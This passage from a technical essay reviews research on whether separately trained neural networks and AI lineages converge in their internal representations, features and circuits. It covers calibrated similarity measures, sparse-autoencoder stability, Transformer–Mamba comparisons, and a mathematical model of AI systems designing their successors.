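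Private data would break the premise of equal outputs and change the co-occurrence statistics that contrastive learners recover. It would also break the agreement between Alice and Bob, but only for the parts of the world where it made their predictions differ. Two laboratories could still share the concept of temperature even if one had secret data on drug trials. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree less with text-embedding models about rarer words, and attributed this to noise from scarce data. Laboratories might likewise agree least on subjects that only one of them has much data about.

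A different objective could remove the target that the models had in common. If a laboratory rewards a model for completing tasks, the model's token probabilities no longer have to match those of any body of text, so two such models are less likely to give equal outputs. Such a model could also leave out connections in the world that don't affect its reward, and would then fail the mediation condition required of Bob. The world-model theorem depends on how far ahead the rewarded goals extend, so two laboratories that both train agents on long tasks would come closer to meeting its premises, even if their agents' token probabilities drifted apart. The agents would then have to contain similar information about how the world responds to actions, but could encode it differently.

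## Evidence from the representations of separately trained models

The theorems about models with equal outputs don't establish how similar real networks are internally, but researchers with access to both networks' activations can measure this directly. Most of the recent dispute about such measurements stems from a single 2024 experiment.

### Images and captions

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models, treating each image and its caption as the same input. They then measured how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model had in common.

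Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, and better vision models shared more with language models. The language models had learned only from text, so they could not have picked up these shared neighbours from images. The CLIP vision models, which had learned from images paired with text, shared more neighbours with the language models than the other vision models did, but this overlap shrank after further training to sort images into fixed categories.

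The overlap reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

They also compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. This comparison is closer to the situation of rival AI laboratories because all the models processed the same kind of input. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

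Models can also become similar because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues point out that many developers aim for human-like reasoning, and that designs that happen to suit the available chips are more likely to succeed. Both factors could make networks similar even if other designs would work equally well.

### How width and depth inflate a score

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, but they and others also reported rising similarity on global measures such as CKA. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can score higher on these global measures without being more alike.

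One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. The top of the CKA fraction adds up one squared dot product for every pair of units, one from each network. Suppose the two layers have d_x and d_y units, that the units are unrelated, and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If we divide each dot product by n − 1, we get the covariance of two units. With unlimited inputs it would be zero, but with n inputs luck leaves it with an average square of 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y pairs of units, so the expected total is

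d_x d_y / (n − 1)

The denominator grows more slowly than the numerator, so the score rises with width. For two layers that each contain d columns of independent random numbers, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for layers of 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers these values, but chance scores still tend to be higher for wider layers.

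Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 layer pairs, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer model give 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288.

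To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues extend the shuffling method described earlier. They apply each shuffle of the captions at every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these chance results exceed. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.20, so the large model is no longer ahead.

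Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap, whose chance level does not depend on width, stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only inputs very close to each other showed no similarity after calibration. More capable models were therefore more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern.

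This calibration removes only the similarity that would appear between unrelated representations. Similarity from a shared architecture or from training on the same web pages remains, because shuffling the inputs eliminates it from the baseline. A calibrated score is therefore not evidence that two models reached the same representation independently.

### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours are about 1% of the 1,024-item test set, which may not be very local. If only three captions are about trains, the ten nearest neighbours of a train caption must include captions about something else. Two models might agree on those just because the test set contains nothing closer.

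Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 inputs but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was always 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. The two models grouped items into similar broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. For example, the nearest images to a photograph of a car might show cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions might describe the same make of car.

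Koepke and colleagues had another AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each image. Longer descriptions brought the language models closer to the vision models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even then, the similarity was well below that between two vision models or two language models.

The trend with capability also weakened. With a million items, stronger language models no longer had a higher overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10, although they still did when k was 1% of the collection. On the original 1,024 items, Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, some of them stronger than Llama-3-70B, the best model in the 2024 experiment. When they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the overlap levelled off, and a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the overlap of the newer ones less accurately than the newer models' average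 did. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks that are closer to plain text prediction.

Most of this evidence has little bearing on whether rival laboratories' models are converging, because those models all learn from text, often along with images. As the collection of inputs grew, pairs of models that processed the same kind of input stayed much more similar than pairs that processed different kinds. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs in collections of up to a million. Shared ancestry could explain this agreement, since both models come from the same developer. But the similarity between DINOv2 and CLIP, which have no training recipe in common, was also far more stable than that between any vision model and language model, though it was lower than the similarity between models from one family.

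### Tests of different strength

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models share neighbourhoods but not global geometry, and Koepke and colleagues concluded that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputed the claim that convergence is only local. It compared minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs into one network with the smallest possible total distance. After calibration, vision and language models shared more of these links as they grew, although they agreed much less on distances.

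Shi and colleagues argue that these conclusions conflict partly because the tests differ in strength. In simplified form, two models can agree exactly on:

1. all distances between inputs
2. all distances after rescaling, which gives a CKA of 1
3. the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the furthest
4. for each input, the ranking of the others from nearest to furthest
5. for each input, the set of its k nearest neighbours.

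Two models that agree at one level also agree at every level below it, but not necessarily at the levels above. Models that agree at level 3 also have the same spanning tree. Two models can have the same tree without having the same neighbour sets, and vice versa. The idealised learners that Huh and colleagues analysed agree at the first level, but their experiment measured neighbour overlap, which tests only for agreement at the last level.

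Shi and colleagues then examined how much each result depended on the choice of test. They measured the overlap at k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, which makes the test finer as the set grows. The median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for pairs of one vision model and one language model. It fell much less for pairs of vision models, and it hardly changed for pairs of language models that had the same design but different random starting weights.

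The drop that Koepke and colleagues found is therefore at least partly a change of scale, so overlaps from two studies are comparable only if k is a similar share of the inputs in both. The drop is still evidence against vision and language models sharing fine structure, since a pair that did would have kept its overlap, as the pairs of language models did.

A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. Most of the apparent global agreement was therefore the same local agreement measured another way.

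The result about global similarity depended on taking the highest score over all pairs of layers before calibrating. The threshold for that maximum depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and in some model families it rises with model size faster than the score does. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the first LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through each model or at its end, the trend in CKA kept the same direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

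Global convergence between vision and language models therefore remains an open question. The trends are also fragile. In the BLOOMZ family, preparing the activations differently reversed the trend at the middle layer for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

### How training affects which tests two runs pass

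Shi and colleagues also asked which tests two separate training runs reliably pass. They proved two results for simple models, one about the training procedure and one about the objective.

The first model compresses an input x into a shorter list of numbers h = Ex and then reconstructs x as Wh. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, many representations h are equally good. If training proceeds in very small steps, the quantity

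EEᵀ − WᵀW

keeps its initial value throughout. Two runs with different random starting weights therefore end with different geometries, and more data does not bring them together. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference.

In an experiment without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs passed the tests of distances, CKA or neighbour sets at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, pairs reliably passed all three tests when trained on 4,096 or more examples. In image-recognition networks, weight decay again made the distances at the last layer agree, but when the training set was large, the neighbour sets agreed in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

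The second result concerns two objectives for contrastive learners, the kind that Huh and colleagues analysed. In a simplified setting with unlimited data, a squared distance D under one objective becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the other, where t is a setting of the training procedure. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The second is still larger, but by a factor of only 2.2 instead of 4. The two learners thus come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Agreement on the exact order took a great deal of data even for eight inputs: none of 96 pairs had it with about 270 million examples, and 94 had it with about 17 billion.

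Real networks did worse than this theory predicts. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs failed even the neighbour-set test. If the same is true of language models, changing the objective in one AI lineage could make its representations less like those of other lineages, even if they all trained on the same data.

### Networks that predict what happens next

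So far the evidence concerns networks that process images or text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, such as pushing an object or moving through a maze. In each system, a fixed vision model turned each image into activations, and a six-layer Transformer, the predictor, learned to predict the next set of activations. The predictors had the same basic design but took their inputs from different vision models. Most of the vision models were Transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older design that slides small filters across an image.

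In five simulated tasks, the researchers chose one well-performing predictor as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it during training. For most tasks, the overlap rose clearly over the first ten passes through the data when the vision model was SigLIP or MAE, two Transformers trained in quite different ways. After one pass, the predictors' overlap was usually lower than that of the vision models, and it often rose again as they learned to predict, so the predictors did not simply inherit their similarity from the vision models.

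The predictor that used ResNet remained different from the others. Poor performance can't fully explain this, because it reached the goal in 76% of maze trials, slightly more often than predictors using the larger versions of DINOv2. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but they tested only one vision model of this type, so they can't rule out other causes, such as how it was trained.

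They also used small trained networks to join the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, a combination of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 100% for each predictor alone. In a harder task with a wall, the same combination succeeded in 62% of trials, and a combination of the first layers of the MAE predictor and the last layers of the DINOv2 predictor succeeded in only 2%. Success in one environment was therefore a poor guide to whether two predictors would work together in another.

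A shared task and a shared predictor design can thus make representations more alike even when the inputs differ. But when Li and colleagues extended training to about 50 passes, the overlap rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and the task.

### Language models from different developers

The most relevant comparison for AI lineages is between language models from different developers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and the much older GPT-2. Wu and Khosla gave every model the same sentences and, for each model, listed the distances between its representations of all pairs of sentences at the second-to-last layer. They calculated the rank correlation between two models' lists, which is 1 if the models put all the distances in the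 same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

On ordinary web text, the average correlation was about 0.53. It fell to 0.31 when Wu and Khosla counted only sentences within the nearest 20% of the set, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. So the broad arrangement of sentences was moderately similar across these models, but the order of distances between close neighbours was not very similar. Small differences between models can easily reorder distances that are nearly equal, which may explain part of the drop.

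Koepke and colleagues found much higher agreement. They used a similar correlation on long descriptions of images, picked the best-matching layers, and got values of 0.92 or more between language models, including some from different families. With the short original captions, one pair from different families scored only 0.75. A single similarity score for two companies' models would therefore mean little without knowing which texts and layers were used.

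Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement was based on by giving one model the original sentences and the other model altered ones. Swapping the roles in a sentence, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly reduced the agreement. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. For many sentences, then, the models seem to agree mostly on which words are present. Each model might still encode who deceived whom, for example, in a way that barely affects this score and that other models don't share.

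Outsiders cannot run such tests on the newest Claude, GPT or Gemini models, because the companies do not release the weights. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compared what models write. Qiao, Ding and Fan gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families, released between 2019 and 2026, and used a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers. For 21 of the 32 models, the most similar model came from the same family. But newer models' answers were, on average, closer to those of other families. This held with four different encoding networks.

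The trend is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Qiao and colleagues compared each model with models of all ages from other families, so a new model could be closer to this whole group even if the newest models had not moved closer to each other. GPT-2, the oldest model in the study, was also by far the most unusual, and one extreme early point can make such a trend steeper. Similar answers can also come from different internals, as the example of Lyon and Paris showed.

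### Comparing models at one time and following them over time

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, comparing existing models of different sizes or abilities. Whether lineages converge depends on how they change from one generation to the next, and that trend can be the opposite of the cross-sectional one. The invented numbers below show how many of ten nearest neighbours the models of two laboratories share.

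| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 4 | 6 |
| Third generation | 3 | 5 |

In each generation, the large models are more alike than the small ones, so a study of a single generation would find that similarity rises with size. Across generations, however, the laboratories' models are becoming less alike at both sizes. This could happen if the laboratories' data or training objectives drifted apart while the effect of size stayed the same. If each laboratory replaced its small models with large ones, the overlap would rise from 4 to 5, and the effect of size would hide the drift.

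The effect of a model's size is also hard to isolate. Larger models in a family are usually both wider and deeper, and newer models also differ from older ones in their data and training. So when more capable models have more similar representations, we cannot tell which of these differences is the cause.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of copies of the same language models trained from different random starting points. The predictions at first stayed about equally far apart, then quickly became more alike, and then diverged sharply. Late in training they slowly grew more alike again, faster in the larger models, but this did not happen in the smaller ones. Comparing the models at only two points in training could therefore have shown either convergence or divergence, depending on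 the points chosen. The study measured differences in outputs within single training runs, but lineages could also switch between converging and diverging from one generation to the next.

Lineages can also diverge after a long period of similarity. One of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, but only after generation 30,000. Two AI lineages could likewise look alike for many generations, then diverge when one adopts a new architecture or objective.

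A direct test would need at least two laboratories to keep every generation of their models, as Lenski's team keeps frozen bacteria. Researchers could then run the same texts through each generation, choosing the layers in advance and keeping k at a fixed share of the inputs. As a baseline, each laboratory would also need to train several models from the same recipe with different random starting weights, to show how much two models differ by chance.

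## Evidence from features, circuits and reasoning steps

Similarity scores such as CKA measure how similarly networks represent their inputs, but they don't measure how the networks use those representations. To learn whether separately trained models also compute in similar ways, researchers have to compare smaller parts, such as single neurons, features and circuits, and the steps each model takes to reach an answer.

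### Universality and clock arithmetic

The idea that models share features and circuits is older than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In *Zoom in*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The last claim became known as universality.

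A counterexample came three years later from modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers had already worked out how one small Transformer does such sums. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On the clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, the position of 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and found a different one in a network with a slightly different design. Both networks worked with 59 numbers instead of 12, and both arranged them in circles.

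The second network uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 9 and 4 all lie on the straight line that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7, because each of these pairs adds up to 1 on a clock. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices.

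If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is zero, so the sum can't be worked out from the midpoint. The network makes up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

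The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention makes easy. The Pizza network had a fixed attention pattern and could not do this, so it used a method that needs only absolute values. Changing other settings or the random starting weights could also change the algorithm. So even for arithmetic this simple, networks that represented numbers in the same circular way could use different algorithms.

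*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 reply, argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. It re-examined one of the original Pizza networks and found that each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, such as roughly every fourth number. Several groups with different spacings together single out one answer. Clock networks do the same. This paper and the one it replies to can both be right, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The difference between Clock and Pizza still matters to someone who wants to edit a network, because the two break in different ways.

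### Neurons that recur between training runs

Nobody can reverse-engineer a whole language model like this, but researchers can check which of its parts reappear when they train it again. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models trained from different random starting points. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over five million tokens of text. They then subtracted the best correlation found in a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

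Only 5.7% of neurons counted as universal at the latest training checkpoint examined. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

These few neurons seem to matter a great deal, since switching them off changed the models' predictions substantially. Switching off the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little, which is surprising because they made up about 94% of the neurons. This result needs replication in larger models.

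The low share of universal neurons is also weaker evidence of divergence than it looks, because features often involve many neurons, and two models could share a feature without sharing any neurons. Researchers can look for features directly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but this method introduces another problem.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the tool?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The two SAEs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs trained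 on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings.

If researchers trained one SAE on Claude and another on GPT and found that 30% of the features matched, they could not conclude that the models were different, because the features of two SAEs trained on Claude alone might match no better.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activations. Removing unstable features had little effect, even when they removed four times as many.

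The unstable features from different SAEs lay in much the same part of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs can divide up the same few dimensions along different axes, as if one surveyor measured north and east and another north-east and north-west. The SAEs then seem to disagree if we compare single features, but not if we compare the whole region.

Some of the disagreement also comes from too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even the smaller sample was enough to reconstruct the activations fairly well. More data does not remove all of the disagreement, since the unstable share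 in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Transformers and state-space models

To separate the tool's noise from real differences between models, a study has to measure both. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Universality* for Pythia, a Transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that reads text in order and compresses it into a running summary of fixed size. They matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity was most strongly correlated with it, then averaged these correlations.

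| Comparison with Pythia's features | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training only | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia with a different random seed | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appeared even when the model was the same. Retraining the model lowered the average score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search in Mamba had twice as many features to choose from, which may have raised its score slightly. Even so, these results are good evidence that a large change of architecture can leave most features in place.

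However, the two models learned from the same text and split it into the same tokens, while rival laboratories' models share neither. The features that matched best were also mostly simple ones, such as those that respond to one particular word or punctuation mark, and features for more complex ideas matched less well. This pattern was weaker between two sets of SAEs on one model, so it seems to come largely from the models rather than the SAEs. If it holds more generally, features for abstract properties, such as an intention to deceive, would match least well between models from different lineages.

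A more recent comparison of the same architectures lacked such controls. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features were strongly aligned with a Pythia feature. The score for each pair of features was the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for strong alignment at 0.35 after seeing that the best matches all scored between 0.23 and 0.41. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38 by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs of features, so the 99.98% figure is very weak evidence that the two models learned similar features.

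Shared features don't guarantee shared circuits, so Wang and colleagues also traced a circuit in Mamba that researchers already knew from Transformers. The circuit performs induction, repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. If an article mentions the *Lyon Courier* and "Lyon" comes up again later, the model predicts "Courier". In a Transformer, one attention head marks "Courier" as the word that followed "Lyon". When "Lyon" reappears, another head finds the earlier word with that mark and copies it.

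Mamba can't look back at earlier words, so it has to store the pair in its running summary. Wang and colleagues swapped in internal states from a slightly different text and found that Mamba combines the two words with a filter that covers a few neighbouring positions, and stores the result one word late, at the word after "Courier". As with Clock and Pizza, the two methods are alike only in outline. Both architectures store which word followed which and look it up later, but with different parts and at different positions.

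*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found a similar split on an artificial task in which a network infers a hidden state from a series of clues. A Transformer and a Mamba model both did this accurately and arranged their activations in the same shape, with clusters at the corners of the space of possible beliefs. The Transformer reached this result by comparing positions through attention, and Mamba by selecting what to keep in its summary.

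Directly altering the models' activations can reveal larger differences. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, removed parts of the activations that they associated with factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the right answer a lower probability. On sentences about capitals, perplexity rose from 40 to 231 in Mamba but fell from 121 to 79 in a GPT-2 of similar size. They interpret this as a sign that Mamba stores its knowledge in relatively few, overlapping parts. But the GPT-2 had been trained on different text, so architecture may not be the only cause.

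### What, where and how in two code models

Two Transformers from different companies can also differ in where they process the same thing. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared coding models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek on 58 elements of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust. One such element is the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. For each element, Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever the element was doing its job in a program, but not when the same word appeared in a comment or a piece of text. The share of such neurons shows how much circuitry a model has for the element itself rather than the word.

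The elements with the most circuitry of this kind were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the circuitry was clearest at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The circuits also built up differently. For simple commands such as "import", many neurons became active in Qwen's second and third layers, while almost none were active in DeepSeek until about layer 10.

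Wilam concludes that universality holds for what a model represents but not for how it organises the computation. The claim about representation may be too strong. The study didn't match individual neurons or circuits between the models, and Wilam notes that an element tends to have more circuitry if its keyword is unambiguous. The models' rankings could therefore agree just because both models are sensitive to ambiguity. The causal evidence is also limited to Qwen and Python, where switching off the neurons clearly had the expected effect for four of the seven elements listed.

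### From reading a problem to answering it

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), the broadest study of this kind, also examines where models stop being alike. Usama and Chang gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

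For each model, Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer correctly. They treated the first layer at which a probe beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. By this measure, the models encoded the problems in similar ways but then processed them differently.

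Models were less alike on problems that most of them solved (CKA 0.830) than on problems that few solved (0.897). Usama and Chang found that on hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which could make them all produce a similar, unspecific summary. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. However, the Clock and Pizza networks show that even arithmetic can be done in more than one way.

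Usama and Chang then tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. To find out whether the models used this information, they removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. This changed only 1.5% of answers on the few problems that every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that most models had solved. The probe may simply have detected how hard each problem was, which would help it predict failure in any model even if the models don't use that information to find their answers.

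The most unexpected result was that untrained models with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained models (0.612). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the Transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar.

The CKA scores lack the calibration for chance described earlier, and chance alone could produce most of the 0.864. By the formula d/(n + d), two unrelated layers with 4,096 random units each would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which width does not inflate, is also higher for untrained models (59%) than for trained ones (44%). Untrained networks might be alike because they all pass on surface properties of the text. They don't seem to share learned features, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that very few SAE features were stable when they used an untrained GPT-2.

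Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, because a model's layers all have the same width. But the size of the drop may depend on how the researchers divided and matched the layers. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison of layers at different depths, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Also, the point at which a probe can predict success is not necessarily the point at which the model's answer becomes fixed.

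The study used only activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. It therefore provides little evidence about the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and most dated from 2024. Results for the newest models from the leading laboratories might differ in either direction.

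### The same picture from very different networks

All the trained networks compared so far learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Some of their similarity may come from this method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with a very different way of finding a network.

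The experiments used small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Because each hidden neuron also has a value at every position, researchers can display that neuron's activity as an image and see how the network builds the final picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they found interesting. The software made random changes to the weights and sometimes added neurons or connections, so the networks grew from simple beginnings over many generations. Nobody set a target image. One lineage produced a picture of a skull, and Kumar and colleagues then trained a network by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull.

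The two networks' outputs matched, but their hidden neurons looked completely different. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be separate affect each other. For example, changing the hair colour in an image might also change the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network came much closer to having one part for each regularity in the picture.

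A network that draws a symmetrical face using a single part for symmetry could widen both cheeks with one change, while a fractured network that draws each cheek separately would need two matching changes. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the Picbreeder networks were far better at producing meaningful variations of their images. The difference was not visible in the original images, but it mattered once the networks were changed.

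The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training for a specific objective tends to produce disorganised internals, including in large models. If this is right, an AI lineage that changed how it searches for successors could diverge internally from the others, even if its models kept giving the same answers. For example, one laboratory's system might start to grow networks in stages and keep those that do something new, while another's continued to train a fixed design towards a fixed target. Lineages that all kept to gradient descent would be more likely to share the kind of disorganisation it produces, though each could be fractured in its own way.

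The experiment doesn't show which part of the search made the difference. Picbreeder had no fixed target, let the architecture grow, relied on human taste and made random changes instead of using gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues suspect the single fixed objective more than gradient descent, and expect that evolutionary methods with such an objective would often produce fractured networks too. Changing the learning algorithm might therefore have little effect on a model's internals, while training towards a different series of goals with the same algorithm might change them greatly.

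The network that draws a skull is also very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and use it as an analogy for large models. A network that draws one image has few demands to meet, so many different internals can work. A language model has to reuse what it knows in many contexts, which should penalise at least some kinds of fracture, and the close match between Pythia's and Mamba's features suggests that training on the same text can produce a good deal of common structure. But those two models also shared a training objective and gradient descent. Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the training method would require language models that learned from the same text by different methods, and in 2025 Kumar and colleagues knew of no established way to make gradient descent open-ended like Picbreeder.

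## What changes when each generation designs the next

The skull in Picbreeder and the differences between Lenski's bacteria came from random changes, but an AI system usually has a reason for changing its successor. Deliberate changes could make lineages more alike if good designers tend to find the same improvements, or less alike if each follows its own habits. The evidence so far consists of mathematical models and small experiments in which AI systems rewrite their own prompts or code.

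### How design differs from mutation

A mutation usually changes a small part of a genome, and a later mutation can undo it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) points out that an AI system could design a successor almost entirely different from itself. Two lineages could therefore diverge in a single generation, and could lose what they inherited from a common ancestor much faster than bacteria can.

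A designer can also look ahead. Natural selection can't preserve a harmful mutation for the sake of a later benefit, which is partly why citrate use took so long to evolve in Lenski's E. coli experiment. An AI system could accept a weaker successor if it expected later generations to gain from the change. Two lineages with good foresight could both reach a design that blind search would rarely find, but they could also make different forecasts and choose different designs.

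Because mutations are roughly reversible, biologists can model a population as moving around a fixed set of genotypes until it settles into a stable mixture. Harris doesn't expect AI lineages to settle this way. The number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage that keeps producing new designs would practically never return to an old one.

Finally, people control which AI systems produce successors. A laboratory can't dictate which successors its current system proposes, but it can decide which of them get computing power.

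### Harris's tree of programs

Harris represents all the programs that could ever arise as an infinite tree. The starting program is the root, and each program's possible successors branch off from it. Three quantities describe what happens on the tree:

- Qₙₘ is the probability that program m, when it designs a successor, produces program n.
- fₘ is the fitness of program m, meaning how much computing power people allocate to its descendants.
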